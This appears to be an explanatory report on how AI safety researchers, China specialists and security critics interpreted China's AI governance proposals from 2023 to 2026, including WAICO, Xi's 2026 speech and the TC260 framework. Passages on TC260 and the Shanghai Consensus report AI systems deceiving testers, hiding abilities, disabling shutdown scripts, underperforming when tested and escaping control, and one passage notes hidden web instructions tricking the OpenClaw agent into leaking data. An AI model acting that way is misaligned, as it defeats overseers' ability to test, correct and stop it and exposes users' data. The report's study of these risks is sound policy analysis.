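# How AI safety researchers and advocates responded to China's international AI governance proposals

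## China's proposals and the groups that judged them

Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Chinese government made a series of proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. The first was a list of principles, and the last was a treaty organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The proposals mostly concern access to technology, national sovereignty and help for developing countries. Every text also addresses safety, and a few touch on the fear, shared by many AI researchers, that advanced systems could cause deaths on a huge scale or escape human control.

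Researchers and campaigners who work on that fear had to decide whether Beijing was offering something they could build on. Some thought it might be, and went to Shanghai to talk. Writers who see China mainly as a strategic rival replied that this was naive. The dispute bears on whether China takes part when governments, companies and scientists discuss the most dangerous things AI might do.

### The vocabulary of the debate

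Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change every few months. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or irreversible harm to society through misuse, accident or loss of control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated Chinese think tank, warned at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

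Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, said at the same conference that this could happen once AI systems run their own training. They will then develop faster, Zheng argued, and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Both warnings appear in *Special Edition*, a recap of the 2025 conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group.

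Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Much of the argument over whether China is "racing" the United States is about whether China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first.

Two further terms concern access to the technology. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back after release, which is why Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference that the risks of release grow as the models get stronger. Chinese official texts generally use the broader phrase "open source". Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. The United States has tightened its limits on chip sales to China because it fears that the chips will help China's military and erode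 America's technological lead, as Dawn reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. China has since introduced its own AI export controls, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered in October 2026.

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), dates from February 2025.

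### What China proposed, 2023 to 2026

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that day, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), that AI brings "hard-to-predict risks and challenges" that need a global response. Five days later China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a covering note from China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park about two weeks after Xi's speech.

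The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of a little over a dozen paragraphs of principles. Two phrases stand out for a reader worried about catastrophic risk. The Initiative asks research and development organizations to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and its closing lines support talks within the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on development, security and governance. It also includes more ordinary safety measures: testing and assessment according to a system's level of risk, models that people can review and trace, cooperation against misuse by terrorists and organized crime, and a request that major powers be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

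The Initiative also contains China's complaints about American policy. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the second objection closely fits American chip controls. The Initiative also calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing technology on open-source terms. A government that endorsed the whole Initiative would therefore be taking a position on export controls as well as on human control of AI.

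China issued the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event where it makes many such announcements. The section headed "Maintaining AI safety" covers mostly familiar risks. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) gives particular attention to "data security and privacy protection", and also lists hacking, malware, disinformation, terrorist use and the theft of personal data. It does not mention loss of control by name. The closest it comes is a line about using AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", along with a call for testing systems based on risk levels. It also calls for a governance mechanism "of a global scope", with the United Nations "as the main channel" and a larger voice for developing countries.

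China released two proposals on 26 July 2025, the opening day of the next WAIC. One was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which has thirteen points. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing and evaluating risk, the sharing of information on "AI safety risks and threats", emergency response, and more research into making AI interpretable and safe. Other points also include safety measures. The fifth, on open-source development, includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. The twelfth, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, asks leading AI countries to set up "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that one country could accept another's test results. The eleventh supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue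 first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* discusses that meeting alongside the conference held in Shanghai the same month.

The Action Plan was published on a ministry website, but its official standing is not entirely clear. Concordia AI pointed out that it was issued in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

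The other proposal that day became WAICO. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, told the conference that China wanted to set up a world AI cooperation organization. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as a way to make AI governance "open, inclusive and equitable". The government never published the full speech, but Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, reported that Li also argued that humanity should always control AI. State media added three aims for the new body: more cooperation on innovation, a narrower gap between countries with and without AI, and better coordinated governance. It would "tentatively" be based in Shanghai, but there was no timetable for setting it up. That autumn Xi repeated the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in South Korea. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*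 recorded that he described the organization's work as collaboration on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

Stan noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) that no country had formally announced it would join the organization until the signing ceremony. Twenty-nine countries did so there. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists ministers and senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The ministry says the organization is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

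The founding agreement is a little more specific. According to a summary by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the last of the four purposes in Article 2 is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. The other three concern a human-centred approach to AI, fair conditions for its development, and wider access to it. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI, which excludes the military uses mentioned in the 2023 Initiative.

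Eight more states, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the members at that point by region. Most were from Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia, and none were from the European Union. The United States was not a member either. By 10 November membership had reached 38, and China had become the first member whose legislature approved the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations for full operation were still going on.

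Xi opened the 2026 conference in person on 17 July, the day after the signing. The speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), contains the most direct safety language in this series of proposals. Xi said AI should be "always under human control", called for early warning and emergency response systems, and urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in the DigiChina collection that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In the same passage as the line on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The pledges that included numbers were for development: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and an AI weather-warning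 system for 30 countries.

Alongside these multilateral proposals, China and the United States opened a government dialogue on AI in May 2026, Concordia AI reported that month.

### Who responded

Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, are frontier-risk organizations, meaning research or advocacy groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Such groups tend to search long diplomatic texts for the parts that could make disaster less likely. In its account of the 2025 Action Plan, Concordia AI openly picks out risk assessment, mutually recognized testing, threat information and open-source safety guidelines from a document that is mainly about industry, infrastructure and development.

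Senior scientists have been the most visible respondents. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, spoke at the 2025 conference and compared humanity to someone keeping a tiger cub as a pet. He also met Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a vice minister of science. Just before the conference, Hinton joined the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists on extreme AI risks. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also took part. The participants issued a statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", warning that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They asked developers to give assurances of safety, governments to commit to verifiable red lines (limits on AI behaviour that nobody may cross),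 and funders to fund research into systems that are safe by design. The Concordia AI recap lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, among the signatories.

China specialists at think tanks and consultancies focus on what a phrase means in Chinese policy, how it differs from last year's phrase, and whose authority it carries. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, for instance, noticed that safety was prominent in Xi's 2026 speech, whereas earlier speeches by Chinese leaders usually mentioned it briefly near the end. Schaefer saw the same event as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Many of these specialists have no settled view on catastrophic risk, but the other participants in the debate often rely on them to interpret the Chinese texts.

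AI companies are harder to classify because the proposals concern them and they also take part in the debate. According to DigiChina, in the run-up to the 2026 conference American laboratories had been stressing the risks of China's rise in AI. Twenty-two Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025, and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun signed the Shanghai Consensus.

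National-security critics are writers and officials who judge AI engagement with China mainly by its effect on Western power and security. Much of their material comes from research institutes with a security focus. In 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) started a newsletter on how China uses AI to pursue its national strategies. The first issue, *AI Under Heaven—01*, described the link between the technology and the old "drive for global dominance" as increasingly hard to ignore. At the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, treated WAICO as a sign that Beijing had grown comfortable promoting non-Western aims for governance to the world. Thome barely discusses safety, which is Concordia AI's reason for writing about the conference.

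These groups share members and sometimes hold events together. In July 2025 Concordia AI ran a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Oxford research groups and two institutes at Tsinghua University. Individuals are even harder to classify. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, signed the Shanghai Consensus, which suggests a dovish stance, but four months earlier had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states should deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects.

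Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the co-authors. He had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged Washington to stay ahead of China. In an onstage conversation at the 2025 conference with the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum, Schmidt said the two countries needed to cooperate to keep AI under human control. He proposed red lines, exchanges of personnel and work on non-proliferation.

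## Who explains Chinese AI policy to Western safety audiences

Few Western AI safety researchers read Chinese, so they learn most of what they know about Beijing's position from English translations, newsletters and briefings. A small number of people produce these, and the same names recur. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Paul Triolo helped translate China's 2017 national AI plan for DigiChina, and went to Shanghai in July 2026 as one of the Asia Society's contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026).

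These interpreters do several jobs, often in the same paragraph. They choose which Chinese texts foreigners see, translate them into English, infer from them what the government intends, and argue from that inference for what other governments should do. Readers can ask someone to check a translation, but they have no way of knowing which texts the interpreter passed over. An inference can also be wrong even if every quotation behind it is accurate.

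Readers who don't know Chinese have to choose between interpretations of Beijing's AI policy largely on trust, as with the Communist Party's third plenum, a policy meeting in July 2024. Ng's talk *AI Policy in China*, given to Western safety researchers later that year, quotes the meeting's promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Ng also pointed to official study materials, co-edited by Xi, that list AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, and concluded that this was one of the strongest public signals so far of concern among China's top leaders. The Economist ran the headline "Is Xi Jinping an AI Doomer?" Sheehan (2024) was more cautious in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, finding that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained "tied up in geopolitical competition and technological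 advancement".

### The main interpreters

Concordia AI is probably the closest to the people it describes, and it helps shape some of the policy it explains to foreigners. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, called it an "independent social enterprise" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 podcast interview. It takes part in national committees that set AI standards, advises government bodies and helps Chinese AI companies write safety frameworks. It wrote one such framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

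Concordia AI's newsletter reached its 31st regular issue in October 2026. Its annual *State of AI Safety in China* report is the usual source for figures on the field. The 2026 edition counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and launched the second version at WAIC in July 2026. It held a safety forum at the same conference, where Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar, both spoke.

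Concordia AI's newsletter usually separates background and news from "implications", which helps readers tell reporting from inference, but its headlines can blur the distinction. In late 2025, Concordia AI claimed in one headline that a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders "suggests US-China engagement on AI is possible". The news beneath it included Xi's general remarks on beneficial AI and a promise to put AI on the next summit's agenda.

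Ng was more careful in the 2024 talk, saying that China's binding AI rules had so far dealt mainly with social stability and data security. Developers already had to register their models and assess their safety, Ng said, and regulators "could plausibly" add a test of whether models help with biological weapons if that risk began to worry them. Ng also reported that a Chinese standards committee had advised developers in February 2024 to watch for deception and self-replication in AI systems, but that the first draft of the resulting national standard, in May, did not specify these long-term risks.

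Tse also does advocacy, including an *Op-Ed* for Time magazine headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", which disputes the belief that China's supposed indifference justifies American haste. Tse has long had Western ties, and advised OpenAI on releasing early language models around 2019. In April 2025 Tse was still an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Ng is a research affiliate at Oxford. Her work for Concordia covers UN engagement, the global AI summits and unofficial diplomatic dialogues, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

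It is less clear who pays for this work. The term "social enterprise" describes a purpose and doesn't identify a source of money. Chinese law limits how foreign nonprofits can fund work there. According to EconoTimes, they must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through that partner's bank account. In October 2026, Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". The available donation figures are too broad to confirm this.

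Singer co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its researchers mostly infer where policy is going from Chinese documents and institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gave Western readers their most detailed early account of CnAISDA. Oliver Guest is from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank that works mainly on frontier AI.

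Two projects focus on translation. DigiChina, published on a Stanford University website, pairs translated documents with short comments from specialists who often disagree. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI. Readers help choose what he translates. For the issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they voted for a notice inviting Chinese companies to submit to safety assessments. Readers also pay for the newsletter through voluntary subscriptions that give subscribers nothing extra. The slash in the title of Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* keeps both senses of a Chinese word that Concordia usually translates as "safety".

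Ding has also worked with safety groups. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, looked for common ground between the two countries. His co-authors included people from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS. Looking for common ground is reasonable, but it leads researchers to pay more attention to agreement than to conflict.

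Other groups have different concerns. The Oxford China Policy Lab is a network of University of Oxford researchers who study China and emerging technology. MERICS, the Berlin institute where Arcesati works, studies China, and AI is one of many topics it covers. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator founded it. ASPI's analysts write mainly about Chinese power. The Australian government set up ASPI, and Australia's defence department has been one of its main funders. This doesn't make its translations wrong, but ASPI has as clear an interest in what to translate as Concordia does.

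Safety researchers then filter this material again for each other. The *China x AI Reference list* first appeared in February 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many of them write, because its compilers found existing reading lists too short or out of date. Podcast hosts do something similar. After talking to Tse, the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked why China had turned down Nvidia's H20 chips if it was in an all-out race for AGI. He admitted he had never been to China and could not rule out a hidden agenda. Refusing the chips would also make sense if the government wanted to race later with its own chips.

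### MIRI's memo of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a frontier-risk organization in Berkeley, California, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Such an agreement would need China's participation, so MIRI has good reason to look for evidence that China might agree. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a three-page MIRI memo from April 2026, collects statements from Chinese officials and scientists that MIRI says demonstrate "their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

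MIRI mostly selected from English sources. The footnotes lead to official English versions of Chinese texts, Western news reports and three of the interpreters above (DigiChina, Carnegie and Concordia). MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that "reckless competition" over AI would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everybody ignores. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, who said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

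MIRI revised the memo in July. The new version opens with Xi's speech at that month's WAIC and adds remarks by Xue Lan and the Chinese AI scientist Yi Zeng from a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders. It repeats a mistake from the April text, which dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025. The association was launched in February 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* described its events in Paris. The most likely explanation is that MIRI took the date from the Carnegie study, published on 16 June 2025, which the memo cites in its next sentence.

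Both versions of the memo say that Andrew Yao warned of "existential risks" not long after CnAISDA's founding. The warning appeared in the South China Morning Post on 24 June 2025, about four months after the launch. The memo also says that Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, all in CnAISDA's leadership, have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. It supports this with quotations from Yao and Yi Zeng, but in its only quotation from Xue, added in July, he complains that international agreements on AI are fragmented.

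In July, MIRI also paraphrased Xi loosely in the memo, writing that he had "warned that AI could escape human control". The line it quoted was Xi's call for measures to forestall loss of control. The difference is slight, but the paraphrase turns a policy instruction into a personal warning. MIRI updated the memo again on 13 October and removed the paraphrase, leaving Xi's own words.

The memo's biggest gap is in its evidence, which consists entirely of statements and signatures. Nearly all the officials it quotes were speaking to foreigners, at the UN, in Davos or at an international conference. The clearest exception in the April version was the Economist's account of the third plenum, where the Party was instructing its own officials, and MIRI dropped this in July without explanation. In both versions, only academics use the words "extinction" and "existential", while the officials talk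 about control, rules and cooperation.

Some contrary evidence was available before April. The Global AI Governance Initiative that MIRI quotes also contains a complaint about supply-chain restrictions, which suggests that China might attach conditions to its cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

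More explanations appeared after the July revision. In September, several American AI leaders called for slower development. Lee (2026) reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The same month, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, and Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one was a threat to the political regime. Lily Kuo of the New York Times suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down and arresting whoever was responsible. Her article also ran in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

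The memo also leaves out company behaviour. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, and found published safety results for 31 of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds that only nine of those 31 had results out by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately, but this is still evidence about their conduct that a reader of the memo would not know to ask for.

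In MIRI's defence, it openly presents its list as good news in the title. Some people in Washington claim that China will never discuss limits on AI, and a list of counterexamples is a fair answer to them. The list is much weaker evidence that China would accept a particular limit, such as a halt. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older post on the forum LessWrong by somebody who appears to be writing from China, compares this to nuclear policy, where a country's regulation of its own power stations does not show that it is interested in arms reduction.

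### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Politico first reported the visit on 18 November. Maxwell (2026) summarized Politico's story the same day in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, written for the local news site SFist. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and attended events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's requests for comment.

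Maxwell quotes no critics of the visit, but the news came out just after the United States and nine allies had signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China. Two Republican lawmakers had also reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. At such a tense time, a report that a Beijing organization had briefed OpenAI's staff was bound to raise questions about whose view the staff were hearing.

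One worry is that Concordia cannot speak freely. The LessWrong post describes the general pressure in China: "Weird ideas are penalized a lot more harshly here." China also amended its Charity Law in 2023 to say that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, as EconoTimes notes. That law may not cover Concordia, which is a social enterprise, but Concordia still needs good relations with officials to keep its place on standards committees.

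Concordia also has an interest in engagement, because it would lose much of its audience if American labs decided that talking to China was pointless. This interest can influence its work without anyone being dishonest, for example through which document it translates first or which doubt it leaves for the last paragraph. Western groups that organize dialogues with China have a similar interest. Security institutes have the opposite one, since alarm about China brings them readers.

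Concordia's published work is somewhat reassuring, because an organization that only wanted to flatter China would not have published some of it. Concordia reported the think tank's low ranking of loss of control, and also that most coding models in a Chinese evaluation lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It called the plans for what became WAICO "vague". In early 2026, its monitoring found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. But most of this criticism is of companies or of gaps in documents. A harder test would be publishing a claim that Xi's safety language was insincere, which would be hard for anybody based in Beijing.

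The reply is that access is worth these limits. If Concordia's staff had not been in the hall for Li Qiang's 2025 speech, Western readers would have had only the state media's version. More distant institutes can lack this access. Beijing sanctioned MERICS in 2021 in retaliation for European sanctions over Xinjiang, so it cannot count on invitations to Shanghai. Some former American officials make a similar case for government talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they think AI safety discussions give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

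The reply seems right about facts, such as what a Chinese standard requires or who attended a meeting. An insider with some constraints is a better source on these than none, and other translators can often check the answer. The reply is less convincing about intentions. Ng told Politico that American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can answer that, and neither Xi nor Trump agreed to slow anything at their September summit. Maxwell reports the researchers' question but not Concordia's answer.

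## Whether Chinese officials and Western researchers mean the same by AI safety

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually associate safety with accidents and security with enemies, so a translator often has to choose between them. For example, in his speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked what happens to anquan once algorithms take part in decisions. Two English versions translate the word differently, and both are correct. The official one, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), has "How to ensure security". The other, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), translated by the AI model Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?"

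Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't show which is meant. English usage doesn't always separate the two clearly either. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

### Four meanings of anquan

In Chinese AI policy, anquan can refer to at least four things. The first is political control of content, which means stopping chatbots from producing text that the Communist Party forbids. The second is cybersecurity, the protection of networks, data and AI systems from attack. The third is preventing people from using a model to make weapons, such as pathogens or nerve agents. The fourth is preventing humans from losing control of AI systems. Frontier-risk organizations care most about weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks large enough to cause a catastrophe, and have little interest in helping China censor chatbots.

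Chinese agencies can mean different things by AI safety, even when they discuss the same product. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

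The Party promised oversight systems for AI safety at its 2024 third plenum, and the promise fits all four meanings. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), already required "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms, mainly to stop politically sensitive content and protect users' rights, and the new systems could have served the same purposes. The promise comes straight after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so it could also be about hacking. Just before that call, the Party lists food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, which would fit a concern about biological weapons. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, later published a commentary calling for "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models, which is closer to a concern about loss of control.

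The Party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section of the document, so Sheehan ruled out that meaning and concluded that the promise concerned large-scale threats to the public. He could not tell which threats, and an official explainer published with the decision made this less clear by mentioning jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations".

### Xi's speech and how specialists read it

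Xi addressed risk in the second of his four main points, where he called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He wanted laws and technical monitoring to "prevent abuses and malicious use", along with early warning and emergency response. These measures could apply to censorship, network engineering or biosecurity. He separately called for efforts to "forestall loss of control" near the end, but did not describe what losing control would look like.

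In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati explains why the phrase "loss of control" still matters. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is less open to these readings, and Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. Xi had raised the subject at a Politburo study session in January, but in a general discussion of future technologies.

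Even so, Arcesati saw no clear sign that China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The word "inherent" was one hint that Xi might have meant flaws in the models themselves. But the day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power, which people could lose even if AI systems obeyed them.

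Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu argued that while Chinese models lagged behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Beijing needs to show that it understands other countries' concerns if it wants to be a credible leader. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". Lu's account is compatible with Arcesati's caution, because a government can change its public position to win credibility abroad even if its leaders don't fear misaligned AI.

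Lu's link between capability and concern has some support from Chinese industry. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks".

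The Asia Society's contributors (Graylin and colleagues), who reported on the same conference, disagreed. Alvin Graylin judged that proposals framed around loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction". His contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. The companies mostly treated safety as compliance, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Graylin thought that proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Paul Triolo, however, called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and thought that the usual Chinese focus on social stability was starting to widen. Kristy Loke argued that Xi's two kinds of risk overlapped with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse.

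Graylin relied on private conversations, which are useful for learning what companies worry about but hard for others to check. The evidence also dates from July, two months before a Chinese government body published a much fuller account of what it thinks AI safety includes.

### The September 2026 framework

That body was TC260, China's main committee for AI safety standards, whose full name describes it as a cybersecurity committee. It released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice of the release from the state news agency Xinhua.

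Xi's phrase in July 2026 was new for him, but the Chinese government had been writing about loss of control for two years through TC260. The 2024 version said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025, TC260 added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, singled out loss of control and the abuse of open-source models as growing concerns in that version.

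The new framework also shows that the officials who turn Xi's words into guidance took his sentence about monitoring, early warning and emergency response to be at least partly about machines that people can't control. TC260 presents the framework partly as an answer to the questions Xi asked in Shanghai. It repeats his sentence almost word for word under the principle of preventing loss of control, right after a sentence about AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

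TC260 warns that such machines might obtain system permissions without authorization, deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, or deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It adds in the preface that AI is starting to improve itself and that people should watch whether this gets beyond human control. A Western safety researcher would recognize these concerns. TC260 also says that poor alignment during training can leave a model without a real grasp of safety rules, which partly answers Arcesati's doubt but doesn't settle what the Politburo believes.

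But the same chapter lists very different dangers. One is that a model might output illegal information, which in China includes banned political content. Another is that "individual countries" might use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. TC260 classes this as an inherent risk of AI, a few pages after it describes models that deceive their testers. Even the word "alignment" does not always mean what Western researchers mean by it. In a passage on training data, TC260 writes that a failure of "value alignment" can lead a model to produce illegal information.

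Loke is right that the concerns overlap, but Xi's "inherent" and "secondary" risks don't correspond neatly to the Western categories of misalignment and misuse. TC260 counts deceptive behaviour as an inherent risk, but puts AI escaping human control under secondary risks, along with effects on society, the environment and ethics. It puts most misuse in a third group, risks of application.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said after the release that Beijing and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "more common ground than people might assume", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). They do share common ground on the list of dangers, but TC260 also says that promoting AI innovation and development is the top priority.

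### What companies and regulators have done

The framework is guidance, and China still has little binding law on frontier risks. Concordia AI found that the AI article added to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new duties for developers. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk.

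In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments announced by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The wording is similar and sometimes identical. Both groups promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal safety structures.

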